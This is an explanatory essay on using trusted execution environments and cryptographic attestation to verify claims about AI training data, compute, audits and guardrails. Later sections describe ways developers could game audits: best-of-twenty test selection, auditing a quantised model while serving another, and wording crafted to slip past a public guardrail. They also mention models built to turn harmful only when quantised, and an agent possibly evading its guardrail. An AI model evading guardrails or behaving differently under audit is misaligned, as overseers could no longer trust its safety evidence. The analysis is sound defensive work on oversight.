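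The methods differ most on the link between data and model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answers because it is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex. For neural networks, a developer that wants to hide both its data and its weights has few options other than a TEE. For audits in general, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs when audits are occasional and the verifier wants to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence it can recheck, and TEEs when the verifier is willing to trust hardware.

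A developer can also combine the methods. It could prove the count of women and the accuracy in zero knowledge, and attest the training in a TEE. An attack on the chip would then cast doubt only on the statement about training. But the statements have to refer to the same files, and a zero-knowledge commitment to a dataset differs from the hash in a TEE's quote even when the dataset is the same. The developer would need something like PAL\*M's proof of binding to show that both belong to the same 24,000 records.

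## What the signed inputs leave open: provenance, labels and omissions

When every statement refers to the same 24,000 records, the lender knows which file the developer measured. It still has to find out whether the measurer computes what its name describes (premise 2), and whether the file contains what the developer says it does and nothing else went into the model (premise 3).

A measurer that counts women needs only a few lines of code, which most programmers could check. Other properties, such as differential privacy, are much harder to measure correctly. Duddu and colleagues use differential privacy as their example when they warn that attested code can still be wrong.

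### Private training that leaks

Suppose the developer's model card also promises that nobody can learn from the classifier whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Differential privacy turns this promise into a mathematical condition. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, state it for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record. For every set *A* of possible results,

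P(Train(*D*) ∈ *A*) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(*D′*) ∈ *A*) + δ.

Here ε measures how much the model can reveal about any one person's record, and δ is a very small allowance. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including a person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training a model this way, computes a separate gradient for every record in a batch at each training step. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit, averages the gradients and adds random noise. With a batch of 64 and a limit of 1, one record can move the average by at most 1/64, so the algorithm adds enough noise to mask a shift of that size.

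*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines a variant whose designers accidentally swapped two operations, so that the program divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. With a batch size of 64, a gradient of length 64 shrinks to 1 and is not clipped. The person whose data produced it then moves the result by 1, which is 64 times as much as the noise can mask. The paper's statistical test confirmed that the algorithm was far less private than claimed. A developer could run this program in a TEE and get a valid proof of training, and a reader who checked the code for clipping and noise would find both.

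Such mistakes are common. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations, even though they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. In Synthcity, which generates artificial datasets, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero, so the library released the true values. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, used the exact number of records in a calculation, but the privacy guarantee treats that number as secret. The error matters mainly for small datasets. A similar problem, reported more than two years earlier, was still unfixed.

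Sometimes the code works correctly, but the reported ε was calculated for a different algorithm. The standard calculation assumes that the program decides at random, separately for each record, whether to include it in a batch. Many developers instead shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches, which is faster, but report the ε for the random method. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) found that the true leakage can be up to four times the reported ε. For one image classifier with a reported ε of 1 and batches of 100, the measured value was at least 3.46, so some results were about 32 times as likely with a person's record as without it. With batches of 1,000, the estimate was 0.96, so the test found no violation. The tests assume a well-informed attacker, but differential privacy is supposed to hold against any attacker.

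A zero-knowledge proof would not help either. Cebere and colleagues point out that it does not show whether the algorithm provides the claimed privacy.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that a measurer could attest the individual steps of DP-SGD. It would help to attest these steps instead of ε itself. If the measurer signed the clipping length, the amount of noise, the way it chose the batches and the number of training steps, the lender could have an expert calculate ε from them, and recalculate it if somebody later found a flaw in the theory.

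### Who vouches for the measurer

One way to address these problems is to publish the measurer's source code and have experts review it. The lender receives the hash of the finished program, so it also needs to know that the program was compiled from the reviewed code. This can be checked if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Ordinary builds often produce different files for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into the program.

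In practice, few TEE projects have builds that outsiders can reproduce. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments and found that 88 had not published their source code, a reference value, or both. The researchers could reproduce ten of the other 27, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. Of the 12 developers they interviewed, ten had not considered reproducibility or did not prioritize it. The deployments were general TEE applications, not measurers for AI. A short counting script should be easier to reproduce than most of them, but PAL\*M's image of a whole virtual machine probably would not be.

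*Kettle* (2026) describes an alternative, the attestable build. A TEE compiles the program and signs the hashes of the source code and the result, so verifiers can check a signature instead of compiling the program again. This makes them depend more on the hardware. Someone also has to rebuild the compiling environment from public source code once to establish its reference value.

Both approaches so far assume that reviewers can read the code. The developer may regard its training or preprocessing program as a trade secret. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes to review such programs automatically inside a TEE. One TEE builds the program and signs the hash of the source code together with the hash of the result. Another runs an audit tool on the same source code and signs

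Sign(*sk*; *h*(source), *h*(build settings), audit settings, verdict).

The signature also covers the hash of any supporting files, such as a formal proof. The lender checks that the source and build settings have the same hashes in both statements, and that the program in the developer's quote is the one from the first statement. The lender learns the verdict without seeing the code.

The reliability of the verdict depends on the audit tool. Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, which scans Python code for security flaws and would be unlikely to detect that a program divides before it clips. The testing tool from Cebere and colleagues would suit this purpose better. It runs an algorithm on two datasets that differ by one record, with the same random numbers, and checks whether the values inside the algorithm differ by more than the amount declared in its code. Imamura also warns that a developer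 could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the lender should specify in advance which audit it wants. The builder and the audit tool must also be open to inspection, or the lender will have to trust whoever supplies their hashes instead of trusting the developer.

Reviewers have to check more than the measurer's own code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious, in a system that Meta built to process private messages in TEEs. In one case, the system loaded settings after the hardware had measured the software, so an insider could have made it run other code while the attestation stayed valid. Meta fixed this flaw before launch.

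Duddu and colleagues leave open who would endorse measurers. A competent programmer could endorse the one that counts women, but one for differential privacy needs a specialist, and there are few of them. It would make sense for developers to share a small public library of measurers, so that one thorough review serves everyone who uses them. Wilde and colleagues similarly point out that a few skilled people can do the rebuilding and publish the hashes for everyone else. But Opacus is public too, so making the library public would not be enough, and it would also need someone responsible for fixing what reviewers find.

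### Eight thousand records marked "female"

Even a flawless measurer counts only what is in the file. The developer or data supplier labelled 8,000 records "female", and the hash is valid whether or not those records describe women.

The developer doesn't have to be dishonest for the count to mislead. Suppose the records arrived without a column for sex and the developer filled it in by guessing from first names, getting 10% of the women and 10% of the men wrong. If *w* is the true number of women, then

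0.9 × *w* + 0.1 × (24,000 − *w*) = 8,000,

which gives *w* = 7,000. The true share is 29.2%, so the data fails the invented 30% rule although the attested share is 33.3%. With errors of 5%, there would be about 7,556 women, or 31.5%, and the data would pass. The lender therefore needs to know how the developer obtained the labels before it can use the count.

A program can search the file for contradictions. The census records also list each person's relationship to the household, so a measurer could flag anyone recorded as both female and a husband. This would catch careless errors, but a developer who wanted to cheat would change both columns.

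The file contains even less evidence of licensing and consent for a program to check. Vandendriessche and colleagues, whose training platform signs its own records, suggest that the bill of materials could include consent and licensing as "explicit, verifiable fields". The signature on such a field shows that nobody has changed the entry since the platform signed it. A developer could copy 50,000 photographs from the web and enter them as "licensed", and the signature would still be valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for content. Their platform checks a dataset's structure, but a well-formed dataset that is poisoned or biased "will evade detection".

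### What a trusted certifier can add

For properties that no program can compute, Laminator relies on certificates. A trusted certifier with its own key *sk*ᶜ might issue

Sign(*sk*ᶜ; *h(D)*, "records from the 1994 US Census").

The proof of training contains the same *h(D)*, so if the certifier is right, the lender can conclude that the developer trained the classifier on census records. The TEE provides no evidence that the data are census records.

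Certificates differ a lot in how much detail they give, and some give only a dataset's name. A name lets the lender recognise a standard dataset but doesn't guarantee what the dataset contains. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention LAION-5B, a public collection of images in which Stanford researchers found many images of child sexual abuse. A certificate that a file was LAION-5B would have been true both before and after that discovery.

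For the photographs, a picture agency could sign a list of the hashes of every image it has licensed to the developer. A measurer would check that each of the 50,000 images in the dataset is on the list. The measurer would have to use the original files, because resizing an image changes its hash, and a proof of preprocessing could connect the originals to the resized versions used in training. The lender would then rely on the agency instead of the developer for confirmation of the licences, and the agency relies on the photographers who told it that the pictures were theirs.

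So a certificate shifts trust from the developer to the certifier, which is worthwhile if the certifier is more trustworthy. The picture agency knows first-hand which licences it sold, and it could lose customers if it lied about them. A consultant paid by the developer to inspect the file can describe its contents but doesn't know first-hand where they came from. The US Census Bureau could confirm which records it released, but not that people told it their real income. The lender should therefore ask exactly what the certifier checked and how it could know.

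A certifier that inspects the file has to see its contents, which is a problem if the data is confidential. The supplier can avoid this by signing the file before handing it to the developer. If the developer then cleans the data, it needs an additional proof for that preprocessing step.

Certificates also go out of date. A licence can expire or a patient can withdraw consent, but the certificate's signature will still be valid. A verifier who needs to know the current status should require a dated certificate and ask the certifier whether anything has changed since.

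### "This was used" and "nothing else was used"

A proof of training shows that the developer used *D*. The verifier often also wants to know that the developer used no other data, such as a second file with a different share of women.

If training starts from random weights, the proof also covers any second data file used in that run. Everything the model learns must come from the dataset, the two configuration files, the random numbers or the program itself. A second file would have to enter as another input, which the measurer would hash.

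This depends on details that the measurer's endorser has to check. Laminator's enclaves can open only the files on a fixed list, but the list may include files that Gramine lets the program read without checking their hash, so the measurer must hash those files itself. It must also generate the random weights itself, and the file that describes the network must not be able to cause weights to be loaded from elsewhere. Language models have a further input, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. PAL\*M includes the tokenizer's hash in the proof of training, but the tokenizer is usually built from a different collection of text, which therefore also has a small influence on the model.

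Most developers of language models start from existing weights, so an attestation of their own training run can't rule out that the model was trained on a given text. The fine-tuning attestation from Chantasantitam and colleagues identifies the starting model, but the verifier also needs that model's proof of training, and so on back to a run that started from random weights. If one of these proofs is missing, the model could have been trained on any text at that stage.

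The exclusion also fails, less visibly, if another model generated some of the training text. The attestation covers that text but not the data the other model was trained on. If that data included medical records, some of the information in them could reach the new model even though *D* contains none of the records.

### An unreported training run

For the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the thing left out may be a whole training run. Suppose the developer of a large language model attests a run of 4 × 10^24 operations, which is well below the threshold. It has also carried out a run of 7 × 10^24 operations that it doesn't mention. Together they come to 1.1 × 10^25. Whether the attestation gives the second run away depends on what that run was for:

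| What the unreported run did | Trace in the attestation | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the weights from which the attested run started | Hash of the starting model | Asking for the starting model's proof of training |
| Trained the attested model further | None | Comparing the attested model with the one in use (premise 4) |
| Trained another model that wrote some of the training text | None | A record of where the text came from, or of the developer's other runs |

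The third case also raises a legal question, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the operations used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total but doesn't mention those used to train the model that generated it.

Authorities currently have to rely mostly on the developer's own report of the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed all relevant runs.

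To support a claim that there was no other large run, the developer would need an inventory of its chips and a record of how they were used. Suppose it had 2,000 chips for a year, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Together they could have carried out about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The attested run accounts for 16% of this capacity, and the rest would be enough for three runs the size of the hidden one. To show that it stayed below the threshold, the developer only has to bring the unexplained part below 6 × 10^24 operations, for example with attestations or logs showing that the chips were used to answer customers' queries. An authority would also want a margin in case the chips had run at more than 40% of their peak speed.

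The account covers only the chips in the inventory, and the developer could have rented more elsewhere. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that the developer owns. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A meter inside every chip would be more reliable, but Ansari cites estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough chips contain it.

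### Copyright opt-outs

An inventory of chips can't show that a model never learned from a particular article, because training on one article takes so little computation. By the approximation 6 × *N* × *D*, training a model with 100 billion parameters on an article of 1,300 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, or two seconds on one of the chips above. To check copyright compliance, the verifier has to search the training data.

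Suppose a newspaper has opted out of AI training and wants evidence that a developer complied. The developer's dataset is secret, and the newspaper doesn't want to give the developer its archive. A measurer in a TEE could take both, search the dataset for the newspaper's articles, and sign the hash of the dataset, the hash of the archive and the number of matches. Zero matches would support the claim that the articles are absent from that dataset, because the measurer has read all of it.

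The newspaper would have to decide what counts as a match. Comparing web addresses is quick, but the developer supplied the addresses and may have altered them, and copies of the articles may have come from other websites that never opted out. Comparing the text is safer. Searching for any run of 50 identical words would find plain copies wherever they came from, but it would miss translations, summaries and copies with one word in every 40 changed. A shorter run would catch more of these but also produce false alarms, since newspapers quote the same speeches and agency reports.

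The developer also has reason to be careful, because anyone who could submit unlimited texts for matching could gradually work out what is in the dataset. The two sides might agree to cap the number of searches, or to have a neutral body submit texts for many publishers at once.

If the preprocessing program only removes text, a result of zero matching articles in the raw data also holds for the final dataset, whereas a nonzero count may change. To extend the zero result to the model, the developer still needs a proof of training that starts from random weights. The developer also has to account for any text that other models wrote, since one of them may have learned from the newspaper and paraphrased it.

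For some articles, the measurer would also need to know when the developer collected them and what the newspaper's terms were that day, because a website may have allowed copying in 2024 and opted out in 2026. A certifier could establish the terms by archiving and signing opt-outs as they appear, but the collection date usually comes from the developer. If the developer downloaded the articles and deleted them before training, the search would not find them, even though the download may already have infringed the newspaper's rights.

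## Linking the attested model to its test results and to the model in use

Evidence about training data applies to the model that the attested run produced, but the lender may be dealing with a different one (premise 4). If the developer hands over the model's file, the lender can check this in seconds by hashing the file and comparing the result with *h(M)*. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret will instead offer the model as an online service, so the lender sees only the model's answers and has no file to hash.

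The company that serves a model may not be the one that trained it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the serving company as a possible adversary, since it could lie about which model it is serving. Users can also be confused about which model they are using without any lie. The forum post *Safety cases we can check together* observes that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow may be different models. The post proposes adding a hash to the name of each version, but without further evidence that hash would be another claim by the company.

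### How an attestable audit works

Suppose a consumer agency has written a secret test to find out how often the developer's language model gives loan applicants bad advice. The developer won't release the weights. The agency won't release the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose the following procedure for two parties in this position:

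1. The developer prepares the model. A TEE starts from a public software image, generates a key pair, and attests the public key together with the image's hash. The developer checks this and encrypts its model *M* so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE compresses *M* into a smaller version *M*ᵩ, signs both hashes, and returns *M*ᵩ encrypted. If *M* is small enough for the audit, the developer can skip this step.
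2. The agency tests the model. The developer uploads the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the agency uploads its encrypted test program and questions. The test program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it can't interfere with the hashing or signing, and returns a single overall score *R*.
3. The TEE publishes the score in a transparency log, with a signature that binds it to the hashes of the model and the test.
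4. The developer serves the model from a third TEE, which fetches the earlier attestations and shuts down if the model it receives has the wrong hash. When an applicant sends a prompt *p*, the TEE returns the answer *x* with Sign(*sk*; *h(M)*, *p*, *x*, *R*).

The last signature resembles the statements on Laminator's inference cards but adds the test score. An applicant who receives harmful advice can take the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

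The developer can't read the agency's test program, so it relies on the sandbox and the single-number output to keep that program from leaking the model's weights. In the published pseudocode for the audit, the signature covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, *R*, although the text describes the score as part of the attestation. An implementation has to sign *R* too, or whoever passes on the result could change the score.

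### The prototype and its cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. These enclaves offered no GPU and limited memory, so the team quantised the model to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the MMLU exam, a summarisation task, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

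| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token cost 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, mainly because the enclave needs a larger machine. A token in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one on the GPU. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio for the 4-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12).

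Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce it to perhaps fivefold. That estimate now looks pessimistic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the overhead of the encrypted connection between processor and GPU at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

### When the audit covers a compressed model

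On MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points below the 16-bit one. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the test program couldn't read the format of about a tenth of the 4-bit model's answers. Without those answers, its accuracy was 57.4%. The paper also gives an unexplained figure of 54.6% for the 16-bit model. If that is its score with unreadable answers counted as wrong, the gap is only about three points when both models are scored the same way.

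The gap matters, whatever its size, because the procedure allows the developer to have *M*ᵩ audited and then serve *M*. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of the compressed model a "valid approximation". The signature from the first step shows that a known program made *M*ᵩ from *M*, but it gives the applicant no evidence that the two models behave alike.

The 4-bit model gave 12 toxic replies out of 500 and the 16-bit model gave 13, but these similar counts don't establish that the two models behave alike. Twelve cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%, and the two models may have failed on different prompts. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites work in which quantised models changed individual answers while their overall accuracy stayed flat. It also notes that the direction of the effect on refusals varies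 by model and method.

An audit could therefore overstate a model's safety whether it tests the compressed version or the full one. According to research cited in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), moderate compression may make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get it to ignore its safety training. The agency's score would then make the full model look safer than it is. A developer could also test the full model and release a compressed one that is less safe. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes findings that compression can undo safety training while a standard measure of text quality still looks good, and that compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had made them unlearn. Researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision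 but harmfully once somebody quantises them.

The remedy is to audit the version that people will use. A confidential GPU can hold the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B, so auditing a compressed version, as this prototype did, is no longer necessary. If a model is too large for the audit hardware, the developer could serve the compressed version that the agency tested.

### Publishing the best of twenty tests

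A signed test result contains no trace of the tests that the developer chose not to publish. Suppose the language model's true accuracy on questions about loans is 80%, and the developer runs twenty attested tests, each with 500 questions drawn independently from the same pool. The standard error of one result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 percentage points. The best of twenty results lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to publish

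80% + 1.87 × 1.79% ≈ 83.3%.

If the lender requires 82%, this model passes a single test about one time in seven, but it passes at least one of twenty tests about 95% of the time. Every signature is valid, and the model is the same in each test. In the Attestable Audits prototype, three processor-only runs of the same 4-bit model ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% on MMLU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in how the model generates text.

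Companies have already done something similar on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To measure the benefit of this practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on this leaderboard, but that conflict of interest doesn't easily explain why identical copies received different scores.

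A developer can also select among prompts without changing the model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with their scores under other plausible instructions. Most developers had reported a score above the median. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and notes that it can happen without intent to deceive, when developers simply report the wording that worked best. A measurer should therefore sign the exact instructions along with the hash of the questions.

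The usual answer to selective reporting is to specify the test in advance. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) asks evaluators to submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect data, and to explain any later deviation. The software tool falsify hashes and timestamps the plan, and will not attest a result if the plan has since changed. According to its documentation, however, a timestamp doesn't show that the test took place afterwards or that the result is true.

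A TEE can help with both points. The measurer can require a time-stamped plan before it starts and then sign the plan's hash together with the result. But a developer that has the questions can still test versions on an ordinary computer first and register a plan once it knows which does best. If the questions are new and secret, the chosen version's score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, even if the developer tried twenty versions beforehand.

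Logging every attested run also helps, because otherwise nobody counts the runs of a public test such as MMLU or knows how many agencies the developer has approached. An agency can already count the runs of its own test, since each one needs a new encrypted upload from it. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, the TEE publishes an entry when it starts, before it receives the model, so the entry for an abandoned run would not identify the model. A better design would log the hashes of the model and the test and wait for the log's receipt before asking the first question. Otherwise, a developer that controls the machine's network connection could block a poor result. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such blocking from their threat model.

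With a complete log, the lender can use the extra tests by averaging all twenty results. The average has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so it is a better estimate than any single result. Singh and colleagues likewise want the leaderboard to publish all scores, with no option to withdraw them.

So far, few evaluators register their plans in advance. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page by the developer of a format for such plans, reports that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found preregistration in the records of 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks it checked.

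### Changes that leave the model's hash alone

Suppose the developer has had the right model audited and has published every result. It can still change how the service behaves, often without altering *h(M)*:

| Change after the audit | Effect on *h(M)* | What the lender would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that changes the weights | New hash | The hash of the model in use |
| Fine-tuning stored as an add-on file, as LoRA allows | None | The add-on's hash |
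| New system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation | None | The prompt's hash |
| Weaker filter on questions or answers | None | The hash of the filter and its settings |
| Routing some questions to a cheaper model | None | Evidence of which model produced each answer |
| Tampering with the program while it runs | None | A monitor that watches the program |

Research cited in *Preserving Fairness and Safety* found that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. If a developer fine-tunes the audited model on 500 examples of polite customer service, the agency's score may no longer apply. A one-line system prompt can do as much damage, such as an instruction to recommend the lender's most expensive loan.

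For the first four rows, the lender can ask for an attestation of the whole configuration. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs one for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The TEE hashes the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. A verifier compares the result with a list of approved hashes, which the agency signed and published when it adopted its policy. Applicants can confirm that the agency used the approved rubric, but they can't see the rubric and so can't tailor their proposals to it. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency keeps the list itself, and would prefer that a regulator or standards body keep it.

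In the lender's case, the configuration hash could be

*c* = *h*(*h*(weights), *h*(system prompt), *h*(filter), *h*(settings)).

The consumer agency would test the complete service, and both the audit and each answer would carry *c*. However, companies change these parts far more often than the weights. A template can leave blanks for the date or the customer's name, but a rewritten system prompt changes *c* and, strictly speaking, requires a new audit. The agency and the developer might agree on a short test for small changes and reserve the full one for new weights.

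### Routing and tampering at run time

Routing is harder to detect. A provider may host a large and a small model under one name and send easy questions to the small one to save money. If both models and the routing program run in the same protected machine, the machine's launch attestation looks the same whichever model answers. Chantasantitam and colleagues also cite attacks that influence the router's choice without altering the models or the code. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, the August 2026 thesis that first presented EVOLVE, adds that a launch attestation misses a malicious version of the model loaded later and corruption of the weights in memory.

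EVOLVE monitors a program's memory writes and function calls. It handles routing by giving each model its own section of memory and letting only the section of the model named in the user's request write the answer. Code that the models share, such as the neural-network arithmetic library, counts as part of the requested model until the answer is finished. The flag in the attestation combines four others, which show whether the requested operation began, whether it finished, whether the program avoided forbidden writes, and whether it avoided forbidden calls. If the small model tried to write the answer to a request for the large one, the monitor would block the write and the lender would see a 0.

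The monitoring costs about half a microsecond per write, and the largest increase for any request was under two milliseconds.

The approach is not ready for the developer's language model. The largest model tested was 29 MB, and all the tests ran on the CPU. EVOLVE can't detect writes on a GPU, and it currently supports only programs that run without an operating system, whereas NVIDIA's drivers need one. The published rules also cover writes to the input, the output and the monitor's own data but don't mention a model's weights, so protecting them seems to depend on keeping them in memory the program can't change.

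Until something similar exists for GPUs, a provider can run each language model in its own protected machine. The attestation then identifies the model that answered, provided nobody has tampered with the machine since launch.

### A proven guardrail is not proven safety

Some developers will want to avoid repeated audits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers them a cheaper kind of evidence, which covers only an AI agent's guardrail. AI agents are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. A guardrail is a program that checks what an agent reads, does or writes and blocks what it classifies as unsafe.

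The developer places its private agent inside a wrapper program that contains an open-source guardrail. The trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, so the measurement excludes the agent. For each response, the TEE signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the user's request and the response. The developer can improve its agent every day without a new audit, and users can still check that the guardrail ran.

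Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response in 210 trials, and verification correctly failed every time. Running in the trusted execution environment (TEE) made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added a tenth of a second.

The guardrails performed much worse. One, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test data, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. If an agent with this guardrail produced 20 unsafe responses and the error rate carried over, about nine would reach users, each with a valid proof. A second guardrail, which checks facts, missed 19% of false statements.

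Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can experiment in private until it finds wording that gets through, and then have its agent use that wording. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also find a way around the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers load only text prompts. In their experiments, the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside service. The attestation showed that the program had made the call, but users had to trust the service to have run the right model.

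Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as "proof-of-safety", a likely confusion that they call a "misalignment of trust". A loan applicant who sees "guardrail verified" beside a chat window will probably take it as a promise that the advice is sound. Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers regard as best practice, but few applicants could judge whether a guardrail meets that standard. The consumer agency could give applicants something easier to interpret by running its secret test on the guardrail and publishing the share of bad advice the guardrail catches, so that the developer would have to show "54%" next to the badge.

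## Whom the verifier must trust when the developer runs the machine

The hardware evidence described so far, from the count of women to the guardrail badge, is reliable only if a genuine processor signed it and nobody else can use that processor's key (premise 1). The lender can't check this itself, so it has to rely on several companies, and often on the developer too, since the developer may own the machine.

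### From Intel's root key to the signed count

The chain of checks on an Intel quote ends at a single key. Intel's certificate for the machine and the machine's certificate for the quoting enclave are below that key in the chain. Fortanix, a security company, explains that Intel calls the key the SGX Root CA, although it also covers TDX. The attestations for the income classifier and the language model therefore depend on the same key.

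PAL\*M adds two links to the chain of trust. The processor's report reaches the quoting enclave through software that the developer controls, so the processor attaches a code that only the hardware can compute, and the quoting enclave checks it before signing. For the GPU's report, the verifier must trust NVIDIA, whose online service Chantasantitam and colleagues used to verify the report.

Several parties could break this chain:

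| Party | What it controls | How a false count could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The root key and the certificates below it | It certifies a key that belongs to no real processor |
| Firmware author, often the chip maker | The code that isolates and measures programs | A flaw or back door lets someone alter protected memory |
| Owner of the machine (a cloud company or the developer) | The building, the host software and the timing of updates | It exploits an unpatched flaw or attacks the hardware |
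| Endorser of measurers | The list of approved program hashes | It approves a program that miscounts |

A chip maker caught issuing false certificates would risk its whole confidential computing business, so deliberate fraud seems unlikely. Mistakes in firmware are much more common, and outsiders can't look for all of them. When Google reviewed Intel's TDX 1.5, it had to leave out the MCHECK component because the source code was not available. Intel corrected flaws in MCHECK in May and August 2025.

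A developer may not need physical access to the hardware to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that a flaw in AMD's protected virtual machines, due to be described in a 2026 conference paper, allowed a malicious cloud host to forge them remotely, and a developer that runs its own AMD server has the same role as that host.

### Revocation and old attestations

If Intel learns that someone has extracted a machine's key, it can revoke that key's certificate. But a developer that extracts a key from its own processor has a strong incentive to hide this, so Intel may never find out.

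Flaws that affect a whole range of processors are easier to deal with. Intel releases a fix and publishes signed data showing which versions are now insecure. The lender's software compares the quote with this data and gets a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". Intel calls this process "TCB recovery", after the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on.

However, the lender has to request the newest data. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers that use the default setting receive it 12 months late. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, but the default data will not reflect them until 10 February 2027. A lender that checks a quote with the default setting in December 2026 may therefore treat a machine as up to date even though it lacks the February fixes.

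Intel allows such grace periods because an immediate change of status could cut off many users whose machines are not yet updated. Updates can take months. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD listed fixes for two flaws on 12 August but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker.

A grace period for updates makes more sense for a running service than for a compliance check. The lender loses little by requiring the developer to update its machine before counting the women. If the lender accepts old versions for a year, a dishonest developer has a year to exploit flaws that are already public.

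Old attestations are harder to deal with. Suppose the developer attested its count and its training in March 2026, and in 2027 Intel discloses a flaw that was there all along. The signatures remain valid. The lender can learn from the new data that the machine was vulnerable, but not whether the developer exploited the flaw.

The developer could also use a key extracted in 2027 to sign a statement backdated to 2026. A transparency log prevents this, because the forged statement would have no entry from 2026. But the log can't reveal a forgery that the developer made and logged before the flaw became public.

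The developer can repeat the count on an updated machine in seconds, but it can't refresh the proof of training in the same way, because a second run would produce a different model. It could retrain and retest the income classifier within minutes and sell the new model instead, but doing this for a large language model would mean paying for the whole training run again.

A check can also fail just because the processor is old. Intel stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities at the end of its servicing lifetime, and from the next TCB recovery on, the processor no longer gets a positive result. A regulator that rechecks a 2026 quote many years later might see a failure even if nobody found a relevant flaw. The lender should therefore store the quote together with Intel's signed verification data from the day of the check.

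### Why compliance is harder than ordinary cloud use

Chip makers developed these protections mainly for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a machine, for example, wants to hide patient records from the cloud company's staff and software. It also wants its results to be correct. The cloud company has little to gain from falsifying them and would lose customers if it got caught.

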